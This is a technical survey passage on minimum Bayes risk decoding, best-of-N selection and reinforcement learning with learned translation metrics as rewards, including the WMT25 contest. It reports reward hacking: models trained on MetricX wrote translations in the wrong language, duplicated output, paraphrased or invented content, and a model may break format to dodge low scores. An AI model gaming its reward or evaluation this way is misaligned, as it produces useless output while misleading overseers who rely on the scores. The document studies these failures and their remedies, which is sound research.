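The mixture is the only answer that breaks the instruction, but it wins because it is moderately similar to every reference. In the last column, scores below 0.7 count as zero, so a candidate gets credit only from references that closely resemble it.

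To measure how common the problem is, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of answers from OLMo 2 13B, an open language model. Each set contained 25 answers of each type, such as sentences, paragraphs, lists and tables. They checked whether MBR's choice from the whole set was also the best of its type, meaning the answer MBR would choose if all the references were of that type. This was true in only 36.3% of cases with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT. Some of the other choices may still have been good, since even the second-best of 25 lists counts as a failure. But the correlation between an answer's rank in the whole set and its rank within its type was only 0.08 with BERTScore and 0.14 with BLEURT, so scores against the whole set are a poor guide to which list is best.

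They tested three changes to the utility:

- The cut-off sets low scores to zero, as in the table.
- Clustering groups the candidates by type, using text embeddings, and runs MBR within the largest group.
- Structure embeddings multiply each score by how similar the two answers are in type, so that references of other types count for less.

With BERTScore, the cut-off raised the share of best-of-type choices by 11.7 percentage points, clustering by 37.3 and structure embeddings by 38.7. The gains with BLEURT were smaller, but the three methods ranked in the same order.

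The effect on answer quality is much less clear. The next table gives win rates with BERTScore as the utility, measured against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and against GPT-4o on MT-Bench.

| Benchmark | Ordinary MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, two turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

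The cut-off helped least at finding the best answer of a type, but it raised the win rate by 13.7 points, by far the largest gain of the nine comparisons. That gain amounts to 11 of 80 prompts, and the cut-off lowered the other two results. Eikema and colleagues also looked for larger gains on prompts with more varied answers and found no clear trend. Prometheus graded the answers by choosing between two at a time, and no people rated them. The paper does not mention swapping the order of the two answers. Prometheus also preferred a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o on most prompts, which is itself a reason to doubt its grading.

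A judge might avoid the mixture because, unlike BERTScore and BLEURT, it reads the prompt. But Wu and colleagues instructed their Llama judges that a good answer should share the content and style of the reference. A judge that follows this instruction would mark down a good email when the reference is a list of steps.

Daheim and Gurevych replace the other samples with a list of possible intentions. For a tutor's reply to a student, the list contains teaching strategies, and a classifier estimates the probability of each. The judge scores each reply for its quality and its fit with each strategy, and the method picks the reply with the highest average score, weighted by the strategies' probabilities. A good reply is therefore not penalized for being unlike the other samples. With 64 candidates and five possible intentions, the method would also need only 320 judgements, compared with 4,096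 for MBR.

With 32 candidates, the chosen tutoring replies beat a random sample 54.3% of the time, according to a separate reward model. A more cautious rule, which maximises the score under the least favourable plausible strategy, beat a random sample 39.3% of the time. The plausible strategies often included giving a generic reply or telling the student the solution, and the cautious rule favoured replies that fit these. The experiments do not include best-of-N with the same judge, so part of the 54.3% may come from choosing among 32 replies.

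### When other samples protect against a judge's mistakes

Direct scoring is easy to exploit because one mistaken high score is enough to win. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, cite an experiment in which best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Their remedy adds the MBR average to the reward *R*:

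$$\hat h = \arg\max_h \Big[ R(h) + \beta\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(h, r_j) \Big]$$

Here *u* is the similarity of two sentence embeddings, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Unusual answers have a low average similarity, so they need a much higher reward to be chosen. Jinnai and colleagues used up to 128 samples and three weak reward models, whose rankings correlated at only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of a stronger one. In most settings, the combination scored higher on the stronger model than either best-of-N or MBR did, but lower than best-of-N on the weak model used to help choose the answers. Less reward hacking would be expected to produce this pattern, although they used the stronger model to tune $\beta$ and collected no human ratings. The similarity term also puts unusually good answers at a disadvantage.

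Averaging the judge's scores over references protects against an exploit only if the exploit depends on the output being unlike the other samples. If the judge gives an output a bonus whichever reference it is compared with, averaging does not remove that bonus.

It also fails when the samples share an error. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) points out that resampling one model tends to repeat its errors, so a wrong answer can win a majority, and drawing more samples then makes that win more certain.

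A judge can sometimes overrule a majority of wrong samples. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges factual questions with deliberately wrong reference answers and asked them to grade by the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. This is a fault in ordinary grading, but in MBR it would stop wrong samples from raising each other's scores. But accuracy hardly changed when the wrong reference matched the judge's own mistaken belief.

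In an invented MBR example, every answer is either correct or contains the same error. A judge that scores answers only by whether they match the reference gives 5 for a match and 1 otherwise. A judge that always rates the correct answer higher gives it 5 or 4, depending on the reference, and gives the error 2 or 1. A judge that always rates the error higher swaps these scores.

| Judge | Samples with the error | Correct answer's average | Error's average |
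|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every reference | 3 of 10 | **3.8** | 2.2 |
| Follows every reference | 6 of 10 | 2.6 | **3.4** |
| Believes the correct answer | 6 of 10 | **4.4** | 1.6 |
| Believes the error | 3 of 10 | 1.7 | **4.3** |

A judge that scores the question correctly can lead to a correct output being chosen even when most samples are wrong, but one that shares the error of a few wrong samples can lead to a wrong output being chosen even when most are correct. The second outcome is more likely when the judge and the generator are related, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. Wu and colleagues used Llama judges for Llama generators in some of their tests.

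Newer judges may give less protection against a wrong majority. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 followed wrong references almost as faithfully as right ones, with its accuracy falling by less than 3 points. The prompt for the Llama judges encourages this by describing each sample as "the best possible answer provided by a human expert".

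## Training a translator on a learned metric as its reward

MBR and best-of-N sampling choose among a model's outputs without changing the model. Developers can also use a metric to train the model through reinforcement learning. The model generates outputs, the metric scores each one, and training uses these scores as rewards to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable.

Training can exploit a metric's faults much further than selection can. One language model trained with MetricX as its only reward wrote 92% of its translations in the wrong language. Adding two checks to the reward fixed this, and human raters then preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's.

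### Faults that MetricX rewarded

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve translation into languages with few human translations to learn from. They had only source sentences, so they used MetricX-24 as a QE metric, without references. Models trained on QE scores alone translated into the wrong language, paraphrased the source without translating it, added or left out content, or wrote the same translation twice. The table shows some of the paper's examples with their predicted error scores (lower is better).

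| Task | Output | MetricX error |
|---|---|---|
| French to German | A translation into Italian | 0.35 |
| French to German | A paraphrase in French | 0.37 |
| English to Spanish | A translation into Portuguese | 1.85 |
| English to Spanish | Spanish, with an added sentence about antibiotics | 3.11 |
| English to Chinese | A paraphrase in English | 0.66 |
| English to Chinese | Chinese, with an invented claim about a company's business | 3.70 |

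An Italian sentence is useless to someone who needs German, but its score is equivalent to about a third of a minor error. Some models repeated the source, which a QE metric can score as perfect. That makes sense if the metric mainly compares meaning, because a copy of the source has exactly the same meaning.

Duplicating a translation raised its score because MetricX takes all its inputs as one text. Liu and colleagues think the metric treated the second copy as a reference that matched the candidate. A model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote its translation twice in every output, but the 8-billion-parameter models did not.

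### The repaired reward

Liu and colleagues call their method WALAR. It adds two checks to the quality score. If *e* is the error score from MetricX and *F* measures how well the words of the source and the translation match, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the translation is in the wrong language} \\ -e + 20F & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To calculate *F*, an embedding model turns every word into a vector and pairs up source and target words with similar meanings. Precision is the share of target words that have a partner, recall is the share of source words that have one, and *F* is their F1 score. Added content lowers precision, and omissions lower recall.

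Suppose the source and a good translation each have ten words, with nine pairs between them. *F* is then 0.9, which adds 18 points to the reward. If the translation has eight more words, all unpaired, *F* falls to 0.64 and adds only 12.9 points. The padding lowers the reward about as much as a major error does in MetricX.

This check has a weakness, because words copied from the source match perfectly. WALAR therefore removes passages in another language before it counts the pairs and identifies the language. The check may also favour word-for-word translations over good free ones. An increase of 0.25 in *F* offsets one major error.

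The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each source sentence, the model generates eight translations. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each translation's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes translations with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable, while a small penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

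The training data covered 1,016 translation directions, with 250 source sentences for each. The next table shows how the reward affected LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual language model. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces. The xCOMET scores use references, and outputs in the wrong language receive the lowest possible score. Scores for both metrics are averages over translation from seven languages.

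| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

Only the full reward brought the average length close to the 62.0 tokens of human translations. The 40-token average for MetricX alone is hard to interpret because the same content takes different numbers of tokens in different languages.

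When the reward included the language check without word matching, xCOMET was higher than with the full reward, but spBLEU was lower than before training. Choosing by xCOMET alone would have selected the version that Liu and colleagues found was adding content. This is another case in which one learned metric did not reveal another's mistakes.

### Results and human ratings

Training with the full reward improved the average scores of all three models that Liu and colleagues tested, over 1,414 translation directions.

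| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 → 14.25 | 54.06 → 57.90 | 11.79 → 10.42 |
| TranslateGemma 4B | 16.01 → 16.97 | 63.16 → 66.14 | 8.32 → 6.75 |
| LLaMAX3 8B | 17.27 → 19.49 | 64.97 → 71.34 | 7.42 → 5.40 |

Part of the LLaMAX gain comes from writing in the right language more often. The share of wrong-language outputs fell by about 3 percentage points. Because each such output had received the minimum score, the drop could account for roughly 2 of the 6 points gained on xCOMET. NLLB, an older translation model with only 1.3 billion parameters, still had a much higher spBLEU score of 24.32.

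The model was trained to maximize its MetricX score, so a higher MetricX score is weak evidence that the translations improved. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model used as a judge, also scored the LLaMAX translations against human references, and their average score rose from 57 to 67 out of 100 after training.

The best evidence comes from native speakers, who compared translations by the original and trained LLaMAX models without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24% from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, and 51% and 10% from English to Kannada, with the rest tied. These are clear improvements, but they cover only two of the 1,414 translation directions, and the comparison does not show whether they came from better wording or fewer gross failures.

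### Which faults a reference would prevent

A human reference would probably stop the trick of writing a translation twice, because the metric would already have a real reference. Experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that it should also reduce additions and omissions.

A reference is less likely to prevent translation into the wrong language, because MetricX-24 scores depend little on which language a text is in, even with a reference. Liu and colleagues evaluated their final models with references but still added a language check. The same check is needed for outputs that paraphrase or copy the source, since they are also in the wrong language.

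Using references also does not ensure that a metric weights errors correctly. Even with human translations as references, the 2020 version of COMET penalized a wrong number much less than a wrong noun.

In *R1-T1*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reference translations to train a model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, that reasons about a sentence before translating it. They first fine-tuned it on about 2,000 translations with written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with two rewards: 1 point for putting the reasoning and translation in the required format, and a COMET score against a human translation.

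COMET scores can be negative, and He and colleagues warn that a model may break the format to avoid a very low score. Using a reference does not prevent this, so they raised all negative scores to zero. This removes the incentive, but it also gives poor and terrible translations the same reward if both scored below zero. They also rounded scores to three decimal places to make training more stable, although this changes a score by at most 0.0005.

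| Training | COMET, trained languages | COMET, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model before instruction tuning | 0.602 | 0.507 |
| Fine-tuning on translations | 0.623 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuning on translations with reasoning | 0.525 | 0.345 |
| R1-T1 | 0.626 | 0.521 |

Reinforcement learning mostly recovered the translation quality the model had lost when it learned to write out its reasoning. The final advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was only 0.003 COMET on the trained languages. COMET was both the reward and the only measure of translation quality, so even this small difference may be metric bias.

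One of the paper's examples gives a further reason for caution. The learned reasoning changes a translation from "the meeting was held" to one describing a "critical meeting" held "to address urgent concerns". He et al. praise the added context, but if the source does not mention urgency, the model has invented it.

### Updating the reward model during training

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward model for translating video subtitles from Chinese to English. It distinguished GPT-4o's translations from weaker ones by Qwen2.5-7B with 99.5% accuracy. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO.

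The rewards kept rising, but the translations were worse than those of a model fine-tuned directly on GPT-4o's output. The trained model had begun to add content that was not in the source. When GPT-4o judged the translations during training, the gap between the model's translations and GPT-4o's own first narrowed and then widened. The reward model had learned to recognise the original Qwen model's mistakes, and its 99.5% accuracy did not extend to the new mistakes that training encouraged.

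RIVAL therefore alternates between training the two models. After each round, the translator produces new translations, and the reward model learns to distinguish them from the strong ones. It also trains on some translations from earlier rounds. The translator then trains on the updated reward.

After two rounds, GPT-4o rated the translations 3.68 on average, compared with 3.46 for direct fine-tuning. A third round lowered the average to 3.53, even though the CometKiwi score rose from 66.27 to 66.49. GPT-4o supplied the strong translations and also graded the results, so its ratings may partly reward imitation of its own style.

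On news text, Li and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. The training data included strong reference translations, but the finished model scored translations without them. The table shows results for English to Chinese.

| Reward | Round | BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Preference only | 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 |
| Preference only | 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 |
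| Preference and predicted BLEU | 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU | 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

When the reward left out the BLEU prediction, the two metrics moved in opposite directions after the first round, but both improved when the reward included it. The combined reward therefore looks safer, although we should expect a model rewarded for predicted BLEU to gain on BLEU. The paper reports that GPT-4o's judgements are consistent with human ones, but its main comparisons include no human ratings.

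### Why selection presses less hard than training

A method that selects one of *n* samples can only output something the model has already produced. Let *P(y)* be the probability that the model produces output *y* in one draw, and *Q(y)* the probability that selection returns it. The output has to appear at least once among the *n* samples, so

$$Q(y) \le 1-\big(1-P(y)\big)^n \le nP(y)$$

Selection can therefore make an output at most *n* times as probable. This also limits how far the whole distribution can move. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of *Q/P* over the selected outputs. No ratio is larger than *n*, so

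$$\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} \le \ln n$$

For 128 samples, the limit is 4.85. The argument makes no assumption about the utility, so it covers COMET, MetricX and language model judges as well as linear utilities. It also covers MBR, where a candidate's score depends on the other samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves the same logarithmic limit for picking the highest-ranked sample.

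For best-of-N with a fixed reward, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter upper limit on the divergence, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.86 for 128 samples. Earlier researchers had treated this formula as the exact divergence, but the paper shows that the true value can be much lower. For instance, if a model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however many samples one draws.

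The first inequality also applies to a whole class of faulty outputs. The table shows the largest share of selected outputs that could have a fault, assuming the metric always scores outputs with that fault highest.

| Chance of the fault in one sample | 8 samples | 128 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 12.0% | 64.1% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
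| 0.05 | 33.7% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The limit is useful for rare faults but gives little protection against common ones.

Training has no such limit, because each update changes the distribution that supplies the next samples. Suppose a certain fault appears in 0.1% of a model's outputs, and the metric always prefers outputs that contain it. If the model learns in each round to imitate exactly the best of eight samples, the fault's probability rises to 0.8% after one round, then to 6.2%, 40% and 98%. Four rounds have the same effect as selecting from 8⁴, or 4,096, samples. Real training takes many smaller steps. What the model learns on one sentence also affects its translations of others, whereas selection treats each sentence separately.

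A penalty on divergence limits this only if it is strong enough. In the standard formulation, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, up to a common factor, where *R* is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.01$, a reward advantage of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a fault by about 22,000, raising its probability from 0.1% to 96%. WALAR used this weight, but these figures do not apply to it directly because GRPO rescales the rewards.

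The rescaling can make small flaws matter more. If seven of eight translations get the same reward and one gets a higher reward, the higher one is rescaled to about 2.6, however small the difference. A flaw that improves the score by 0.1 error points is then reinforced as strongly as a real improvement of 5 points.

The rise in wrong-language outputs from 7.7% to 92.4% does not by itself prove that training went beyond what selection could do. If every sentence had the same 7.7% chance of a wrong-language output, over 92% of sets of 33 samples would include at least one, so selection with a bad enough metric could do the same damage. The exception is sentences that the model almost never translates into the wrong language, because selection would rarely have a wrong-language output to choose.

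Optimizing more strongly for a reward also helps when the reward is good. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMAX on the translation that scored highest out of 32 under the WALAR reward. This raised spBLEU from 17.27 to 18.82, while reinforcement learning raised it to 19.49. Reinforcement learning also scored higher on xCOMET, at 71.34 compared with 67.27.

### How much optimisation a reward model can withstand

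Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised outputs against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score followed

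$$\text{best-of-N: } d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The formula was fitted to results with up to 1,000 samples and also predicted results with up to 60,000.

In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, but it also began to over-optimise at a higher divergence. In one comparison, it reached a higher peak true score than best-of-N. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. The *n*-fold limit bounds how far selection can move, but it does not show that selection is better at every distance.

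They also found that independent, normally distributed errors could not explain their results. Such errors make the reward overstate the gain, but true quality should still rise with the reward. For true quality to fall, the errors must become more serious among the highest-scoring outputs, as when a metric gives an almost perfect score to a translation in the wrong language.

More recent work finds the same problem in selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as best-of-N selection becomes stronger. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies how well a reward model's ranking of a fixed set of candidates matches their true utility. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation persists across training methods, selection methods and model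 sizes.

Aouad and colleagues add the amount of training data to the picture. With *M* human comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

Beyond a divergence of about ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, further optimisation can bring little gain and may do harm. The gain grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%.

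Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The formula fitted well, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, but ln *M* without the square root fitted almost equally well, at 0.990. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of existing samples that imitates reinforcement learning, but they did not train a model on the rewards or collect human preferences. The formula may therefore not describe the kind of drift that RIVAL encountered.

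### Metrics and reward models are close relatives

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models do much the same job. Both score generated text to predict human preferences, and both can learn superficial patterns instead of quality. Yet in an analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations between the two fields made up less than 10% of the total.

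To show the drawbacks of this separation, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi on the hard translation questions in a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that human raters preferred.

| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

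CometKiwi has only 550 million parameters, but it was the best model at judging English-to-Chinese translations and nearly as good as the best at judging English-to-German ones. It was much worse at judging translations into English. A specialised metric can therefore be a strong baseline for a reward model, but not a general replacement for one.

Translation metrics and general reward models also have different purposes. A translation metric usually measures a defined kind of quality, while a general reward model may also have to judge whether an assistant should refuse a request, which depends on the developer's policies. Reward model benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the better of two outputs. Gehrmann points out that this ignores whether the sizes of the model's scores are meaningful, which matters for MBR and for any reward that adds several scores together, as WALAR's does.

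Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods and data but keep their models separate, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Liu and colleagues partly followed this principle when they set the weight of the word-matching score. They chose 20 because it gave the best spBLEU, which is cruder but was not part of the reward, even though xCOMET and MetricX scores were both better at a much lower weight.

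## The 2025 translation contest, where automatic and human rankings disagreed

The organisers of the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT25) ranked translation systems twice, first by automatic scores and then by human ratings. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which its developers trained with xCOMET and a language model judge as rewards, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Human raters never put it alone in first place, and in most pairs they rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro higher. Metric bias probably explains part of the difference, but the contest can't show how much because nobody entered a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without the metric rewards.

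### How the organisers ranked the systems

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers added 24 language models and online services. The published human rankings cover 16 of the 30 language pairs that teams could enter.

Raters used the ESA protocol for 14 of those 16 pairs, scoring segments of roughly 100 words on a scale from 0 to 100. They used MQM for the other two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. The texts were harder than in earlier years because the organisers used a model to select difficult source documents for news, speech and social media. Raters then judged the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most.

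Rating everything would have cost too much, so the organisers used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose about 18 systems per pair. It combines five scorers:

- xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24, which use a human reference;
- CometKiwi-XL, a QE metric;
- the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, working from GEMBA-ESA, a prompt that asks for an ESA-style score without a reference.

For each scorer, AutoRank rescales a system's average score *x*:

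$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{highest} - \text{25th percentile}}$$

Using the 25th percentile instead of the lowest score stops one terrible system from shrinking the differences between the good ones. AutoRank then averages the five values and rescales the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a value equal to the number of systems. An AutoRank of 4.2 is a position on this scale, so it doesn't necessarily mean fourth place.

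*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (August 2025) warns about QE reranking and MBR, and its limitations section adds that some developers had optimised for these metrics during training. The ranking combines several metrics to reduce the problem, but the learned metrics' scores correlate strongly with each other, and some participants had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a reward.

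### What the human raters found

The table compares the two systems in six language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT ("Shy" in the tables) has an AutoRank of 1.0 in all of them. A range such as 8–12 means the ratings could not reliably separate the system from its neighbours. The ranking also includes human translations. The Korean scores are MQM totals with a minus sign, so scores closer to zero are better.

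| Language pair | Shy, human rank | Shy, rating | Gemini, AutoRank | Gemini, human rank | Gemini, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 2–4 | 85.8 |
| Czech to German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 2.5 | 1 | 90.7 |
| English to Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 3.4 | 1 | 88.7 |
| English to Korean | 1–3 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1–3 | −2.7 |
| English to Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 6–11 | 83.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 4 | 60.6 |

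Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues describe Shy-hunyuan-MT's human results as considerably lower than those of the top systems. That description fits Japanese, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic, but it is too harsh overall. Shy-hunyuan-MT's median gap to Gemini was 2.0 points out of 100 in eleven of the ESA pairs, which exclude Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Maasai, where its ratings were below 5. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which has only 7 billion parameters, was also the best small open system in 10 pairs.

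A translation researcher's re-annotation of the Serbian translations supports the more favorable interpretation. The researcher marked errors and exceptionally idiomatic passages in nine versions of each of 40 documents. Shy-hunyuan-MT again ranked near the top, and about 3.5% of its words were in idiomatic passages, roughly the same as for Gemini. Of the 15 error-free translations, Gemini produced seven, Shy-hunyuan-MT five and human translators three.

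Noise in the ratings does not explain the gap well. Raters agreed poorly on Japanese, with a correlation of 0.28 on the segments they all scored, but random disagreement makes ranks less certain without systematically lowering any one system's rank. Each system's Japanese result is also based on 378 annotations.

### How metrics entered the winning system

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy "may be due to" the training signal. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind WALAR and RIVAL, with xCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA prompt given to the language model DeepSeek-V3 as rewards. xCOMET-XXL is a larger version of a metric in AutoRank, and the GEMBA prompt is from the same family as the prompts used by two of AutoRank's judges. CometKiwi, another AutoRank metric, belongs to the same family as xCOMET, so MetricX is the only part of AutoRank from outside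 these two families.

The organisers' summary of the systems lists MBR for eleven teams and QE for nine, but neither for Shy-hunyuan-MT, the system that gained most from AutoRank. Shy-hunyuan-MT may therefore not have reranked its outputs. The summary isn't conclusive, because it leaves out the system's reinforcement learning and could have left out reranking too.

Scores from the individual metrics show where the automatic lead came from.

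| Scorer | Czech: Shy | Czech: Gemini | Arabic: Shy | Arabic: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XL | **0.639** | 0.574 | **0.388** | 0.267 |
| CometKiwi-XL | **0.658** | 0.633 | **0.658** | 0.552 |
| MetricX-24 (errors, lower is better) | **5.5** | 6.2 | **5.7** | 7.6 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | **83.8** | 76.3 | **79.5** |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | **91.5** | 75.0 | **84.5** |
| Human raters | 87.1 | **88.7** | 3.2 | **60.6** |

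All three learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead, including MetricX, which was not used as a reward in training. Both language model judges agreed with the human raters on the order, even though training had used a similar judge as a reward. On a plain average of the two judges' scores, Shy-hunyuan-MT would have come third for Czech and eighth for Egyptian Arabic. But both judges scored GPT-4.1's Czech translations above Shy-hunyuan-MT's, while human raters ranked GPT-4.1 7th–9th, and both scored the Arabic output far too high.

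### What metric optimisation can and cannot explain

Egyptian Arabic is the most dramatic failure but the weakest evidence about metric training. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect they were asked for. QE metrics generally receive no label for the target language, so they would probably not detect this. But CommandR7B and AyaExpanse-8B, two general language models that the organisers only prompted, also scored below 4, so a system could fail this way without any training on a metric.

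Maasai doesn't fit the explanation either. The organisers had no evidence that learned metrics work for Maasai and Bhojpuri, so AutoRank used only chrF++ for those languages. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in AutoRank for Maasai but sixth with human raters. Its rewards did not include chrF++, so this gap can't come from a flaw shared by its rewards and AutoRank. Bhojpuri was the only pair where it did not rank first in AutoRank, and human raters put it last there.

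Model size is another possible cause. A 7-billion-parameter model may have learned less Icelandic or Estonian than Gemini, and Shy-hunyuan-MT trailed by 14.4 and 8.5 points in those languages. That would explain the lower human ratings, but not why the learned metrics did not reflect the gap.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two versions of another model, the 111-billion-parameter Command A. The organisers prompted Command A directly, and a team entered CommandA-WMT, which adds preference training, MBR and a reasoning step. Human raters scored both in eight language pairs, six of which are in the table. Lower AutoRank values are better.

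| Language pair | AutoRank, before and after | Human rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all eight pairs. Human ratings clearly improved in three (English to Czech and the two into Ukrainian), clearly worsened in two (Czech to German and the pair into Egyptian Arabic), and showed no clear difference in the other three. The changes often produced better translations, but AutoRank also improved where human ratings fell sharply. Several things changed at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of MBR.

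Systems that used reranking did not always place lower in the human ranking than in the automatic one. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system that used both MBR and QE, had an AutoRank of 4.2 for English to Chinese, and human raters placed it first, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT.

Better evidence for the organisers' explanation comes from Pombal and colleagues' controlled experiments on metric interference, conducted outside the contest. Choosing translations with one neural metric usually raised the scores of others too, the same pattern as in the Czech and Arabic scores. But they studied selection and the filtering of training data, not reinforcement learning, so their evidence is indirect. A proper test would have the same raters score Shy-hunyuan-MT before and after GRPO.

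Their correction, MINTADJUST, predicts one metric's score from the others, which would have been hard to do here. If xCOMET is the score to correct, the natural predictors are CometKiwi, MetricX and the GEMBA judges. The training may have inflated all of their scores, which would leave only overlap metrics such as chrF as predictors.

### The 2026 contest

AutoRank affected the 2025 results even where human ratings decided the final ranking, because systems that it excluded from human evaluation kept their automatic rank as their official result. For Egyptian Arabic, human raters placed IRB-MT, a small open system, seventh despite its AutoRank of 11.1. It was included in the human evaluation because the organisers gave priority to small open systems. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B had slightly better automatic scores but received no human ratings.

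WMT dropped this step for 2026 and promised human evaluation of every submitted system except obviously broken ones, with dynamic sampling to make the workload manageable (WMT, 2026). The organisers also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. They planned a contrastive evaluation, in which people evaluate "multiple translations at once" (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). They recommended the 2025 Hunyuan system as a starting point for new entries, which may therefore have inherited its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

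The 2026 ratings also show how badly some metrics now rank systems. *Hy-MT3* reproduces their soft pairwise accuracies.

| Scorer | Soft pairwise accuracy, WMT26 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.890 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.724 |

xCOMET-XXL, the metric that Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers used as a reward, did worse than counting matching characters. In the WMT24 test by Pombal and colleagues, which compared one COMET-optimised system with its rivals, chrF was far behind the neural metrics. Widespread optimisation for neural metrics could have caused the reversal, but so could harder texts and a different set of languages.

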